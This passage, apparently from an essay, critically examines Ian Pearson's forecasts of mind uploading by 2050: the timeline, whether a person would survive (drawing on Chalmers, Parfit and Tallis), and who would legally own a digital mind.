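The 2005 dates come from Pearson's interview with *The Observer*, which Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) summarised. TerraDaily reported his explanation that he had extrapolated from how fast computers were improving. Faster computers would help to run a mind, but somebody has to read it out of the brain first. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. A wiring diagram alone is not a working mind, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, which has about 139,000.

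Oddly, Pearson's date for the brain link has stayed at 2050. In the 1990s, he expected superhuman computers to invent the technology that would let people catch up with them. His date for those computers later slipped by about ten years, which should have delayed the link too, unless something else sped it up, and he hasn't explained what that was.

The *Sun* interview also made immortality sound closer than Pearson's own dates allow. He said that anyone under 50 had a good chance of it, since someone born in 1970 would be 90 in 2060, when he expected ordinary people to be able to afford it. But probably fewer than half of British people born in 1970 will live to 90. He also told readers under 40 that they probably wouldn't die "unless you get a nasty disease", though disease causes most deaths.

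Newspapers have repeated the forecast without updating it. Jamaica Gleaner's *Futurologist says the rich and famous could live forever by 2050* (2025) repeated it that June with two quotations from Pearson. One matches the 2018 *Sun* interview and the other his 2016 report, so the article doesn't show that he still thought 2050 was right after looking at the recent science. Other forecasters also use the date. GCSP's *Homo HURAQUS 2050* (2025) predicts an augmented human with its own species name for the same year.

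VRROOM's *In 2050, We Will Attend Our Own Funerals*, a reprint of a *Daily Mail* article, quotes a critic, the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who called such technologies a "joke" and was appalled that rich people might try to live forever at their descendants' expense. He is objecting to the unfairness of immortality rather than its feasibility. Pearson partly answers this, since he expects the price to fall from millions of pounds to hundreds and thinks Britain's National Health Service might provide a free android. He would also limit how many bodies each person could own, because he calculated that if everyone in Britain had ten, 600 million people would live there.

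### Whether you would survive

The usual objection to mind uploading is that the computer would hold only a copy of you, and you would still die. *Digital Immortality* (2007), a neurologist's blog post, argued that without continuity, "you die and a mental doppelganger takes your place". The same objection applies to the backups in Pearson's early essay. A copy that wakes up after a fatal car crash may remember your life, but on this view the person in the crash has still died.

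His blog post of July 2018 seems to avoid the problem. XenAddons' *By 2050 humans will attend own funerals as robots* quotes his forecast that by around 2050 about 99% of your mind will run on outside computers. You would have expanded your mind gradually, using the computers for memory, senses and intelligence. VRROOM quotes his claim that the mind "isn't uploaded, it simply grows into the new platform". When your body died, you would lose only the last 1%, connect to an android and attend your own funeral.

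Whether you survive the death of your brain depends largely on what the 99% measures. If your phone held 99% of the facts you rely on, you wouldn't survive as the phone. If outside computers did 99 units of thinking for every one your brain did, 99% of the thinking would continue after your brain died. But the lost 1% would be everything you had before you bought the computers, and it might include all your experiences.

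Pearson's argument works only if the computers take over what the brain does rather than just add to it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, examined a process of this kind, in which a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron and learns to imitate it. Once the imitation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, and the process repeats until no neurons are left. The whole system behaves exactly as before at every step.

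Chalmers argued that consciousness would most likely remain throughout the replacement. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would make the difference between full experience and none, which seems very unlikely. If it faded gradually, people would lose much of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, which he also found implausible. The blog Cold Takes extends the thought experiment by removing the digital neurons from the head and feeding them the same signals on a computer. This is close to what Pearson expects to happen when the body dies.

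Chalmers's argument is good, but it isn't proof. People with partial replacements would say they felt fine whether or not they did, because he stipulates that their behaviour doesn't change. His case therefore depends on how hard it is to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. Some people who go blind after brain damage do insist that they can see, but their brains are malfunctioning, whereas those of the people in the thought experiment function perfectly.

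Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis rejects this outright, saying in VRROOM's article that the brain "is not computable". Tallis argues more carefully that living brain tissue is more than its wiring, and that nobody knows how much of its chemistry a copy would need. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it may mean only that the copy has to be more detailed.

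Tallis also objects that an uploaded mind would have no agenda without a body, and would be solitary and empty without a shared world. These objections count against an isolated mind with no body, but Pearson's digital people would have androids, virtual bodies and millions of other minds to talk to. Tallis also argues that a mind can't consist of information, because something counts as information only when it informs somebody who is already conscious. A supporter of uploading can accept this. On Chalmers's view, the pattern of cause and effect in the running system is what matters, and the stored information is just the plan for building that system.

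The objection about copies is harder to answer. Tallis points out that engineers could make hundreds of copies of him at once, and they can't all be him. Chalmers gives the example of Dave, whose brain survives a scan. There is now a BioDave, who has the original body, and a DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is the real Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave into Dave.

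A gradual process delays this problem, because at first there is only one candidate. Once the mind runs on a server, though, anyone with access can duplicate it. Pearson told *The Sun* that nothing would stop rich people from replicating their minds "millions of times over". One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. Your survival would then depend on whether somebody else has made a better copy, which seems strange. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that strict identity isn't what we should care about. In his view, what matters in survival is that enough of your memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, even if they continue in two people.

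Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but is unsure, and would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain. That seems the right attitude to Pearson's proposal. There is a respectable case that you would survive if computers gradually replaced the brain's own work, but not much of one if they only added to it. Pearson's description of a mind that "grows" sounds more like adding.

While the body was still alive, doctors could partly test whether the person would outlive it. They could anaesthetise the brain and see whether the part of the mind outside it carried on as the same person, with the same memories and concerns. If that part stopped, or could only retrieve information, the person would die with the body. Even a successful test would show only that the outside part could do the brain's work, not that it felt anything.

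### Who would own a digital mind

In 2005 Pearson said little about how copied minds would affect society, as the newspaper column *Copying consciousness* observed at the time. His 2018 post is more thoughtful about these effects than about survival. Vandette (2018), in *Futurist says your memories could be sold like Facebook data*, quotes his warning that you probably won't own the computers your mind runs on, which will belong to Amazon, Google, Facebook, Apple or some successor. According to Fox News' *Eternal life on the horizon?*, he thought the small print might let the company copy your mind, license its data or even own it.

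Pearson imagined a company using copies of one person's mind to run a range of household robots. Each copy would remember being that person and would work for free. People could get into this position by signing an employment contract or trying too many free samples. Families might also keep a relative's mind running against the relative's wishes. Robotics & Automation News (2018) added that a company that also held your genetic code could build an android that looked like you, then give it the opposite of your personality.

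Some of this has begun in a modest form. Companies sell chatbots that imitate dead people using their messages and recordings. People can object when a company changes what such a chatbot says or uses it to sell things, even if they don't believe it is conscious.

Current law would help with parts of Pearson's problem. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat brain data as sensitive personal information, and in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. But California defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. A mind running on a server has no nervous system, so the definition might cover the 1% of your mind in your head but not the 99% in the cloud. The European Union's main data protection law doesn't apply to dead people, although member states can make their own rules.

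Laws on digital replicas come closer to Pearson's worry about small print. Since 2025, California has restricted contract clauses that let a company use a replica of someone's voice or likeness for work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. Another California law requires permission to use replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings. Both laws protect the person being imitated, without giving the replica any rights.

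Pearson's plan could fail for legal reasons even if the technology works. He assumes you will have saved enough to pay for an android after your death. But if you are legally dead once your body dies, your savings go to your heirs, and the mind on the server can't pay its own bills. You could leave the money in a trust, but the trustees would then decide whether to keep you running.

Legal recognition would also settle much of the ownership question. If a digital mind counts as the same person who signed the contract, laws against slavery should stop a company from owning it. If each copy counts as a new person, the original had no right to sign away the copy's freedom. The company can own the mind only if the law treats it as software, and courts may well do so as long as nobody can show that the mind is conscious.
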